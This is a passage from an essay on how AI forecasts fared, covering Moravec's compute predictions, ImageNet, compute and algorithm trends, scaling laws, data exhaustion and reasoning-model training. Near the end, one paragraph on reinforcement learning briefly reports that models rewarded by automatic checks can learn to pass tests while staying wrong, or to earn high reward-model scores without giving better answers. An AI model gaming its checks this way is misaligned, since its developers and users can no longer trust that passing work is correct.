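| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built with an effort like the Apollo Moon programme | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | In about twenty years |
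| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date slipped by more than forty years in a quarter of a century, which a sceptic could fairly criticise, but most of that change came from his assumptions about money. In 1974 he imagined a government spending a few billion dollars, but by the 1980s he had given up on that and was waiting for the machine to become cheap. His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, but the date barely moved after the mid-1980s because computers got cheaper faster than he had expected.

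The hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that could do about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same as floating-point operations, but the card is close to his target in both speed and price. A correct forecast of chip prices does not show whether 10¹⁴ operations per second is enough to match a brain.

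### Thirty years at one MIPS

Many AI researchers scoffed at Moravec's dates and found a few centuries more believable, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years, AI researchers' computers had hardly become faster. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS.

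Moravec attributed the stagnation in AI researchers' computing power partly to how the field spent its money. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers available. In the 1960s they used medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. After funding fell around 1970, they used ageing PDP-10s for most of the decade. By the early 1980s there were many more research groups, and a typical group bought a $100,000 computer. A few years later, individual researchers had their own workstations, which cost about $10,000. Each of these machines ran at roughly 1 MIPS. As computers became cheaper, the field bought more of them and spent less on each. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief, like McCarthy's, that the early machines should have been fast enough.

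Chess was the main public exception. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines. Over forty years, programs went from very poor play to beating the world champion. According to Moravec, this took a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. This supports his theory, since the one well-known area that kept getting faster computers also kept improving. But chess has exact rules and clear outcomes, so chess programs may have been unusually easy to improve by calculation alone.

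After 1990, a 1 MIPS computer cost no more than an ordinary personal computer, and researchers had no reason to buy anything slower. Their computers reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs for reading text, recognising speech and driving on roads then improved, and Moravec noticed that they relied increasingly on learning. At 10 MIPS, the best programs for reading printed text used rules that people had written, but above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unfamiliar typestyles from examples.

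This history weakens the argument that AI was far off because progress had been slow. When Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2009 that researchers had achieved little in fifty years, he was partly describing what people can do with a 1-MIPS computer. But slow hardware does not explain Hanson's findings, because the researchers he asked were mostly judging the two decades after 1990, when their computers were getting faster every year. Faster computers had helped with particular tasks, but experienced researchers did not consider the progress rapid.

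### What Yudkowsky and Legg expected

People who worried about AI risk in 2008 did not generally side with Moravec. In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky wrote that "Moore's Law isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI". He thought the date AI would arrive depended on fundamental research breakthroughs, whose timing is very hard to predict. He agreed with McCarthy and Aaronson on this, though he expected one missing key and Aaronson expected a million.

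Yet Yudkowsky also believed that builders with more computing power would need less understanding. If so, the price of computing should help estimate when advanced AI would be built, though not precisely. He used the idea as a reason to fear faster computers but never based a forecast on it. He also distrusted trained neural networks, so he had little reason to expect that computing power would be used to train them.

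Shane Legg took computing power more seriously, but in 2009 he expected it to stop being the main obstacle. He was right that many-layered neural networks were promising, but he underestimated how much computing power researchers would want for them.

### The 2012 image-recognition result

The best early test of the two theories came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to identify the object in each picture from 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. Each program could make five guesses per picture and was marked wrong if none was correct. The Toronto network got 15.3% of the pictures wrong. The next best entry, which relied on hand-designed visual features, got 26.2% wrong.

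The three described their method in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a convolutional network, the first layer consists of small grids of parameters that the computer slides across the whole picture. Each grid responds strongly to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. The second layer does the same with the responses of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to more complex shapes. The Toronto network had five such layers and three more that turned the results into a score for each category. It had about 60 million parameters, none of them set by hand.

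Most of this was old. Kunihiko Fukushima published a network with this layered structure in 1980. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularized backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each parameter affects the error. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs combined the two in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes.

The newer ideas were comparatively small. Each neuron in the Toronto network passed on its input if it was positive and otherwise gave zero. Earlier networks had used an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends. Changing a parameter there hardly changes the error, so learning slows down. In a smaller trial, the simpler rule made a network learn about six times faster. The team also switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each training step. This, called dropout, made it harder for the network to memorize its examples instead of learning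 general patterns.

The hardware was two graphics chips of a type made for video games. Such chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits a neural network because all its neurons do much the same arithmetic. McCarthy had called parallel machines "somewhat awkward to program", and Krizhevsky had to write special code for these. Training took five to six days.

Running the network on one picture takes about 1.4 billion operations, many more than the network has parameters, because the computer applies each grid at many positions. Calculating the corrections takes about another 2.8 billion, for a total of roughly 4.2 billion per picture. The team went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, so training took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed some 14,000 years, even if it could do a floating-point operation in a single instruction, so no researcher with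 such a machine could have discovered by experiment that the method worked.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton concluded that their results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets to become available". Moravec had made a very similar claim in 1976, which McCarthy had denied.

But the result did not prove that only computing power had been missing. The team also needed a collection of labelled photographs that had not existed in early 2008, so the contest could not separate the effect of computing power from the effect of data. Graphics cards on sale in 2008 were only a few times slower and would have trained a similar network in weeks instead of days. This suggests that the remaining obstacles were the photographs, a few technical tricks and the belief that the attempt was worthwhile.

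It was also only one ability. McCarthy had called learning to classify things "a very limited kind of learning problem", and a program can recognise a dog with very little other information about dogs. He gave the board game Go as a harder example, which he thought showed how little anyone understood about how people play it. People divide a Go position into parts and then consider how the parts interact, which programs could not do. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, so its programmers did not have to work out how people divide up the board.

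Researchers whose own methods lost to larger networks often came away convinced of the importance of computing power. Samuel Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing special structures for vision networks. In a letter excerpted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), he recalled that in early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its makers had used far more computing power to train it. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came back with "the annoying zeal of a convert". The blogger who reposted the letter replied that computing power was necessary but not sufficient. Albanie's experience shows that scale beat one person's ideas, but it doesn't settle whether scale can replace every missing idea.

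### Why training compute grew so fast

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the computing used to train more than a hundred notable systems since the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 700,000 times as much as the Toronto network of 2012. If training compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about fifteenfold in that time.

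The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better chips.

Another way to divide up the growth is to ask how much came from spending more and how much from getting more for each dollar. The amount of computing someone can buy is the money spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys, so the two growth rates multiply. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year:

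3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

That is close to the observed fivefold growth, but the comparison is rough. The training compute figure covers the years since 2020, the chip figure covers only the years since 2023, and Epoch AI gives no starting date for the cost figure. In another analysis, Epoch AI used 1.35 for chips, which would give 4.7. With either chip figure, higher spending accounts for most of the growth. At the first set of rates, spending on a training run would rise about 1,800-fold over six years, while a dollar would buy only about eleven times as much computing.

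Forecasts that relied on Moore's law left most of this out because they tracked how much computing power a fixed sum, often $1,000, would buy. Nordmann may have been right that chip makers would soon reach physical limits, but his warning carries less weight because developers could still train much larger networks by buying more chips.

Unusually, Moravec's first forecasts depended on money. In 1974 he wanted an effort on the scale of Apollo, and he dropped the idea when nobody offered one. By 1998 supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought no one would use them for AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap computers.

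The answer is in an observation Moravec made a few paragraphs later, that people have to learn individually, whereas a trained program can be copied. He expected manufacturers to train software on large central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, and then install copies in huge numbers of robots. But a company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to spend heavily on training the original. Moravec described how the AI industry would work but did not notice what this implied about his dates.

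The sums are now much larger than the ones he gave up on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies' capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026. The whole Apollo programme cost about $300 billion in today's money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it had spent in 2025.

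This spending would have been hard to predict in 2008 because it depended on results. Investors paid for larger models after smaller ones had worked and researchers had found that performance improved predictably with size. Revenue then attracted more investment. The AI company Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. A forecaster in 2008 could still have pointed out that AI researchers were using a tiny share of the world's computing power, and that their share might grow very quickly if some method became profitable.

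The growth also explains why Legg was wrong to think that computing power would soon stop mattering. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second, the speed he expected by 2020, could do the arithmetic for GPT-3 in under four days. A model that needed 10,000 times as much arithmetic would take the same computer about a century.

### Better algorithms

Researchers have also found ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms for language models improve by a factor of about three each year, with a range from two to six. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach this year should take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

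Gains from computing power and better algorithms multiply, so if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the result is like having fifteen times as much computing power with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms contribute about 40% of that total, or between 30% and 53% across Epoch AI's range of estimates. Insight therefore mattered nearly as much as computing power, and possibly a little more.

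Some of the improvements were major inventions. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that lets a computer process all the words of a training text at once instead of one after another. It made much better use of graphics chips, and most later language models use it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Reasoning models also use more computing for each answer, so the new method does not explain all of the faster progress, but progress had been slower when developers simply made the old models larger.

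Critics in 2008 were therefore right that researchers still lacked important ideas. Nobody at the time could have built a current language model, even with today's chips. But the critics wrongly treated the missing ideas as a reason to expect a long wait, or at least assumed that researchers would find them no faster than before. McCarthy was looking for a theory of common sense and of how to represent knowledge. The ideas that mattered were mostly about how to train large networks efficiently, and researchers found them within a few years of each other.

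Computing power also helped researchers find better algorithms. People usually discover a better training method by trying many candidates and keeping those that work, and each trial requires computing power. Some improvements also show up only in large networks. In 1976, Moravec predicted that faster machines would let researchers compare schemes that were then impractical. The figures for compute and algorithms are therefore not fully independent, because some of the apparent gains from insight result from having more computing power.

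Aaronson's best argument was that a long series of insights takes a predictably long time unless something speeds up all the steps at once. Cheap and plentiful computing did speed up many of them. It made experiments quicker in vision, speech, translation and games. These fields had all adopted neural networks, so an improvement found in one often worked in the others. There may have been "a million little keys", as Aaronson said, but researchers could now try them much faster.

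### Limits to further growth

Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold every year, partly because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Since 2020 the time that developers spend training their leading models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI expects it to stop growing at around nine months, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer who starts a run too early has to finish it with older ones and will be overtaken by somebody who starts later.

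Suppose that a model must be ready by a fixed date and that training takes *T* years. A longer run provides more computing time, but the developer has to begin with older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*, the useful amount of computing is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*rT*),

which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. With algorithms improving threefold each year and chips 1.35-fold, *r* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, developers will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could respond by using more chips at once.

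Money is the more serious limit. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started with a 20% share and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. They could not then grow faster than the world's supply.

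From that point, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, even allowing for better chips. If it spends $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend over $8 trillion in 2030. The 2026 figure is already almost 1% of the world's annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. Even without it, Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop, because companies would still be adding chips, the chips would still be improving, and researchers could still find better methods with the computers they had. Its *Trends in AI* page is more optimistic about the near term and describes present trends as apparently set to continue through 2030.

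If spending levels off, more of the progress will have to come from new ideas. These may also become harder to find, since researchers would have less additional computing for experiments. A forecaster who extends the trend of the early 2020s far into the 2030s therefore assumes either that spending on computing keeps doubling or that better algorithms make up the difference.

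## What training data added, and how progress became measurable

A learning program needs examples as well as computing power, and in 2008 good examples were scarce. In March 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that most of their colleagues underrated data. They thought human language was too irregular for theories as elegant as those of physics, and that people who worked on it would get further by using vast amounts of language data.

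"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data," a 2009 paper by three Google researchers, reported that in their experience a simple model with a great deal of data beat a more elaborate one with less. One of the three remembered being excited as a student by a collection of one million English words. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences, up to five words long, from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, and nobody had marked its grammar, but the researchers thought its size more than made up for this. One of their examples was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same method worked badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

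They also explained why programs had done best at speech recognition and translation, which are harder than many other language tasks. People translate documents and write subtitles every day for their own purposes, so examples that match speech to text, or text to its translation, already exist. For most other tasks, researchers had to pay skilled people to label examples, which was slow and expensive, and the experts often disagreed. Writing out knowledge by hand cost even more, with one project spending $10,000 per page to encode a chemistry textbook. At that price, encoding the web's trillion pages would have cost more than a hundred times the world's annual output.

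Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, then at Princeton University, found an affordable way to label photographs in large numbers. They took the names of thousands of kinds of object from a database of English words and searched the web for pictures of each. They paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the object. They presented the first version of the collection, ImageNet, in 2009. By 2012, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, it held more than 15 million labelled pictures, while most earlier collections had only tens of thousands. Having three people look at each of 15 million pictures for two seconds would take 25,000 hours in total, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person.

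If the Toronto network of 2012 had been trained on only tens of thousands of pictures, it would probably have memorized them without learning what a dog looks like in general, and faster chips could not have solved that problem.

### Predicting the next token

ImageNet's size still depended on how much labour its makers could buy. Halevy and colleagues recommended learning from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it. The language models they described mostly counted word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most a trillion of them. Counts alone give a program little basis for handling a sequence that isn't in the text. A neural network can do better because it can learn to treat similar passages in similar ways.

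Predicting text was an old idea. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage to measure how predictable English is. Engineers train a language model on a similar task:

1. A program splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several.
2. The network receives the beginning of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
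3. The program looks up the token that actually comes next, here "Paris", and calculates the loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. If *p* was 25%, the loss is 1.39. If it was 50%, the loss is 0.69.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.
5. It repeats the procedure for the next position in the text, and so on to the end.

A passage of 1,001 tokens therefore provides 1,000 examples. The text already contains all the answers, so nobody has to label anything.

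A network can get better at this seemingly narrow task by learning many other things. It has to store facts to predict the end of a sentence about France, and it will predict the end of a worked sum better if it can do arithmetic. But training rewards the network for matching the text, whether or not it is true, so if most writers make the same mistake, the network lowers its loss by repeating it.

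*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at OpenAI collected such text. They took web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept a page only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. Those users had voted for their own reasons, but their votes gave OpenAI a free, rough check on quality. The resulting dataset contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. If each token counts as an example, it had about 1,500 times as many examples as ImageNet had pictures.

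In 2015, Andrew Ng said that programs had used nearly all the matching English and Chinese texts. The shortage he described was of paired examples; ordinary text in either language was still plentiful. He also said that researchers had not yet found the right way for computers to learn by observing. Predicting the next token was a large part of the answer, at least for what people had written down.

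### Scaling laws

Once researchers could easily get more data, they wanted to know how much it would help. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They wrote that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas researchers have more control over how much data and computing power they use. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same distinction between insight and grind when they explained why nobody could predict the date of human-level AI.

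Hestness and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger portions of a training set, roughly doubling the portion each time, and looked for the best size of network for each. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about fifty years of processing time on graphics chips. In all four, the error followed a power law:

error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*),

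where *m* is the number of training examples and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers had to measure. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. For translation *b* was about 0.128, so each doubling cut the error by about 8%, and halving it took some 225 times as much data. Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for transformers. They varied the number of parameters, *N*, from 768 to 1.5 billion and the number of training tokens, *D*, from 22 million to 23 billion. When only one of the two limited performance, the loss was

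*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 or *L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095.

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%. The network's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, hardly mattered.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so total compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a total of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

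Kaplan and colleagues advised that if developers had ten times as much compute, they should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Over the next two years, developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the mistake to the size of the training steps. Engineers make the steps smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group had planned all its runs for the same length and used measurements from partway through to represent shorter runs. The steps were still large at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in runs planned to be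 shorter.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can be certain how a writer will continue. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

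DeepMind tested the formula on Gopher, its largest language model, by training a smaller model called Chinchilla with about the same compute. The table shows the formula worked out for both models, with rounded entries.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6*ND* | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
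| Ideal predictor, *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Too few parameters, *A*/*N*^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Too little data, *B*/*D*^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Too little data added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as too few parameters did, so its builders should have used more of their compute on data and less on parameters. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget does not explain its advantage. If it had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the two budgets equal, its predicted loss would be 1.944, still lower than Gopher's. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

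The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The constants themselves later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the formula fitted these results badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's own advice. Hoffmann's group had rounded β too much, and a mistake in its fitting program had made the program stop too early, as members of the group confirmed. The new fit was

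*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap is less than half as large as under the original formula. The corrected formula also supports the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

Researchers still use formulas of this kind to plan large training runs from small ones. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) fitted one to small runs and predicted the loss of a run with 33 times as much compute to within 1.1%. In 2008 nobody could have told an investor what a hundredfold increase in spending on AI would achieve, but by 2022 a developer could at least say how much it would reduce the loss.

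### Loss and ability

Nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but the difference was small: by Hoffmann's original constants, the typical probability it gave the correct next token was 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. The gap was larger on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Even so, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

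In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters tried to predict such scores directly and guessed too low. On average, they expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher, but when Hoffmann and colleagues had both models write without a prompt, an automatic classifier rated their text about equally toxic.

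Aaronson wrote in 2023 that no one understood deep learning well enough to predict "which capabilities will emerge at which scale". A forecaster with the scaling laws and a guess about future budgets could have estimated a model's loss several years ahead, but not when a model would be able to write software or do research.

The laws also solved only half of the problem with Hanson's estimates, which was that researchers had no scale for measuring the distance to human ability. Loss is such a scale, and researchers can estimate its endpoint, which is perfect prediction of text. But nobody knows where on that scale human-level AI lies.

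### What learning theory had predicted

Hestness and colleagues measured values of the exponent *b* between 0.07 and 0.35, while most earlier theory gave 0.5 or 1. They could find no theory that explained their results. Halving the error takes four times as much data when *b* is 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07.

In a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post, Misha Belkin admitted that this body of theory had seemed in 2010 to rule out the progress that followed. Even in hindsight, he did not think anyone could have foreseen that progress from the methods of the time.

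His admission is a better excuse than ignorance. Not knowing how to build AI was no reason to rule out an early date, but a learning theorist in 2010 seemed to have one. Much of the theory concerned how many examples a program needs before its results on new cases are sure to resemble its results in training. That number grows with the program's capacity to memorize, so the theory offered no useful guarantee for a network with many more parameters than examples, such as the Toronto network, which had fifty parameters for every picture.

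But the lack of a guarantee was not evidence that networks would fail. Hestness and colleagues noted that the theoretical limits on error were usually loose and sometimes "vacuous", meaning that they ruled nothing out. A network proven only to have an error below 100% may still work very well. Theorists who predicted failure because they had no guarantee were making a mistake like the one Yudkowsky had accused Aaronson of, treating the limits of their own understanding as a fact about how hard the problem was.

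### Whether the text will run out

Hoffmann's result was a new reason to expect slower progress. If parameters and data must grow together, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, and the supply of human writing is limited. Aaronson reported in 2023 that many of his academic colleagues were confident that language models would soon stop improving for this reason, though he did not know whether they were right. That year, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the growth of AI systems.

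Epoch AI published the best-known projection, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. An update with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032. The original paper had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, but other researchers had since shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that a model could learn from the same text several times.

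Their new estimate started with Google's index, which held about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each number, gave 510 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40% of this was good enough to use and, after accounting for repeated use, put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

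Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest known run would need about 41 trillion tokens. But if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach the level they projected in less than three years, so the 2028 date could still prove about right.

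Progress would not stop at that point, because developers could keep adding parameters. The corrected formula suggests that more text of the same kind would help little by then. With 300 trillion tokens, the term for too little data is only 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. But every run used to fit the formula had hundreds of times less data, and nobody knows what abilities might come from removing the last hundredth of a point.

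### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text, but training on such text can damage later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained indiscriminately on the output of other models suffer irreversible defects, because rare kinds of content disappear. For example, suppose that 1% of texts mention an unusual fact, and a model learns from a sample of 100 texts. There is a 37% chance that the sample omits the fact. If it does, the model cannot pass the fact on to the next model, and other rare facts can be lost the same way in each generation.

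Developers have mostly avoided this by having models rewrite text written by people. According to Roberts and colleagues, such rewrites were a standard part of training data by 2026. A model might turn a web page into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers.

Roberts and colleagues tested whether this helps when text is scarce. They trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of human text, used it to rewrite that text, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The new model beat the best one trained on the originals alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Without rewrites, the largest model began to get worse after three passes through the text.

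This is surprising, because the rewriter had seen only the same 5 billion tokens. The rewrites presumably make the information easier to learn by presenting it in several forms. The result also shows that a model can outperform the one that wrote part of its training data. But the experiment was tiny by commercial standards, and it does not show how far developers can stretch hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar method but still predicts that the largest models may fall well short of their potential for lack of data.

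### Learning from answers that a program can check

The other response to the shortage was to stop relying on text alone. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can learn from its own attempts. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The model receives a question with a known answer, writes out its reasoning, and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program compares that answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the model's parameters to increase the average reward.

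In one common version, the model tries each question several times. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts did 0.75 better than average and the others 0.25 worse. The training program makes everything the model wrote in the two correct attempts, including the reasoning, a little more likely, and everything in the other six a little less likely. This training needs only questions and a way to check the answers, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

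This method became central to the reasoning models released from 2024 onwards, such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 began to go back over its own reasoning during training, though nobody had programmed it to. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after the first reasoning models than before, although the colleagues Aaronson mentioned had expected models to level off. Shane Legg had argued in 2009 that reinforcement learning belonged in the design of an AGI.

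Reinforcement learning still depended on training with text, because it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has only about an 8% chance of getting at least one of the eight right. A network not trained on text would practically never solve a mathematics problem by chance. Developers therefore train a model to predict text until it can solve some problems, and then use rewards to improve it. The same difficulty returns whenever they move to a subject in which the model can solve almost no problems.

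The method also needs a reliable check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends rewards calculated by a program because they need little computation, are consistent and are hard to game, provided that passing the check is the same as achieving the goal. The two often differ. For example, a program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong, and a model rewarded for writing such a program will learn to do it again. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's proposal, arguing that a machine that learned to produce smiles might not make anyone happy.

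Many tasks have no automatic check, a problem that *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether advice is wise or a policy is fair. In these cases, developers commonly train a second model on people's judgements and use its scores as the reward. They then depend again on human-labelled examples, and they risk training the first model to get high scores without giving better answers.

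## How forecasts moved as systems improved, 2016 to 2026

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about human-level AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They kept the wording of the questions nearly the same, so the answers show how expectations changed as language models improved. Other people forecast test scores and prizes only a few years ahead, and anyone can now check those forecasts against the results. One group pushed its forecasts later during 2025, but by November 2026 it thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers within about a year.

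### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which the team sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied (21%) estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2012, Müller and Bostrom had asked only when machines could do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. Because that standard is easier to meet, later dates in Grace's surveys don't show that researchers had become more sceptical.

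The table uses the comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | People surveyed | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
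|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
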